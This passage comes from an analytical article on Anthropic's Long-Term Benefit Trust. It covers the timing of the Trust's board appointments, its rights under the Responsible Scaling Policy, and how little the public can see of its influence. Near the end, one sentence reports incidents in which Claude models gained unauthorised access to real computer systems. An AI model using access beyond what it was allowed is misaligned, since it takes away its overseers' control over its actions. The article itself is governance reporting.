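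Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. loops guessed that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October. Anthropic's *Announcements* name no successor between its filing for a public offering in late October and the start of its investor roadshow on 10 November. It is unclear whether the Trust had filled the seat by December.

### Who completed the majority in April 2026?

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, which means at least four of its seven members. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan account for three, and Anthropic did not identify the fourth. It had mentioned the Trust when announcing Kreps and Hastings but not when announcing Liddell, so Stein-Perlman guessed that the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as the fourth.

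He thought so because he believed that her seat had passed from the common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it. The board's membership a year later fits this account. Akash Pasricha, also of The Information, listed five directors in November 2025: the two Amodeis, Kreps, Hastings and the investor Yasmin Razavi. By then the Trust was entitled to fill three of the five seats but had chosen only two directors. Since Razavi held the investors' seat, one of the Amodeis probably held the Trust's third seat.

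According to loops, both Amodeis held common stockholders' seats by autumn 2026, when the board had seven seats, which leaves Liddell in the Trust's fourth seat. The timing supports this, because the Trust gained its right to a fourth seat in February, the month Liddell arrived. It would also be odd to call Daniela Amodei "Trust-appointed" if the trustees had merely never replaced her. Most likely, she held a Trust seat until early 2026 and Liddell completed the majority that Anthropic announced in April. A filing that named the holder of each Class T seat would confirm or refute this.

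Whether the trustees had really chosen a majority depends on who the fourth director was. If it was Daniela Amodei, they had picked only three of the seven directors, and those three would have needed her vote to dismiss the chief executive, her brother, over the other directors' objections. If it was Liddell, four directors from outside the company could have outvoted the other three.

That majority did not last long. Narasimhan joined on 14 April and Kreps left on 22 May, so it existed for 38 days.

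### How slowly the seats filled

| Trust seat | When the Trust could fill it | Appointee | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023, according to the original plan | Kreps, May 2024 | 5 to 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Liddell, February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Narasimhan, April 2026 | 2 months |
| Kreps's seat again | 22 May 2026 | None by 7 October | At least 4½ months |

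The table matches each new right with the next person the Trust appointed, on the assumption that Liddell was one of them. The autumn 2023 date comes from a Vox article quoted in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The two 2024 dates come from the schedule TIME published that spring.

By this count, the trustees waited 17 months to use their right to choose most of the board. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It met that deadline about a year early, but the deadline was only the latest date allowed.

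There are innocent explanations. Good directors for a company like Anthropic are hard to find, and for much of this period only three part-time trustees were looking. The trustees may also have been satisfied with the existing board. If so, they chose to leave Daniela Amodei in place, and the threat of replacement may have influenced the board without being carried out.

The 2026 vacancy is harder to excuse because the trustees by then had three years' experience finding directors. They let their majority lapse for months while Anthropic was preparing a public offering that would reshape its voting rights, which was when outside directors had the most to negotiate.

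### What the trustees have done besides fill seats

Trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg's unnamed source. Anthropic says they advise its leaders on critical decisions and Bernanke will also contribute to its economic research. This gives the trustees a chance to hear about problems early, but it could also turn them into consultants, whom the company can ignore more easily than people who control board seats.

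Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also entitled the trustees to information. Commitments quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's article required the company to share the results of its safety evaluations promptly with the board and the Trust. A designated officer had to report to both every quarter and point out any failures to carry out the policy. Under the 2024 version, executives also had to tell both bodies about a decision to release a model and send them the supporting report before going ahead, but the policy did not let the trustees refuse a release.

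The most specific claim of influence comes from an anonymous account, which says that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful model that the company first offered only to selected organisations. If true, this would be a good example of oversight. However, Anthropic's executives had their own reasons for caution with that model, so the trustees may have encouraged something already under way, and the anonymous account is not enough to establish whether they changed the outcome.

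The board also has a safety and risk committee. It could give the Trust's directors a regular place to question managers about a failed evaluation, but the public cannot tell whether the committee has ever delayed or changed a release.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier promise to halt development if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. Few decisions are closer to the Trust's purpose. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a say, but nobody has published what they advised. If the board voted after Liddell joined that month, the Trust had probably chosen three of its six members. Those three could have prevented a majority by voting no together, although the chief executive might have had a casting vote to break the tie.

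The trustees may have argued against the change and lost, or they may have agreed that stopping alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. They may also have won concessions that the final text doesn't credit to them. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, though each would support a different conclusion about the Trust.

The same difficulty applies to the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company later planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Trustees or their directors may have insisted on that review, or they may have heard about it only after managers had decided. At the time the Trust was one director short, and within a week Cuéllar left it for the company.

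### Decisions that leave no public trace

There is no public record of the trustees removing a director, stopping a release or reversing an executive's decision. One reader of Stein-Perlman's article argued that most boards are not very effective, so outsiders should assume the same of the Trust until they see evidence otherwise. Another suggested that the Trust might be powerful and that Anthropic might keep quiet about it because proof could frighten investors who remembered OpenAI's crisis. This is possible, but to accept it the public would have to treat Anthropic's silence as evidence of the Trust's power.

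Anthropic could publish how often the trustees objected to a planned release, how many days' notice they received, and whether the plan changed, all without revealing technical secrets. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee had to answer similar questions in Elon Musk's lawsuit, but no Anthropic trustee has faced them in court.

The public offering will make changes to the board easier to follow. A listed American company generally has to report within four business days that a director has left or that it has filled a seat outside a stockholder meeting. The report on a new director generally has to disclose any arrangement under which someone selected them. Had Anthropic been listed in February, its filing would probably have shown whether the Trust chose Liddell. These rules do not cover the trustees, so if one resigned in protest over a dangerous model, the company might announce only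 that the trustee's term had ended.
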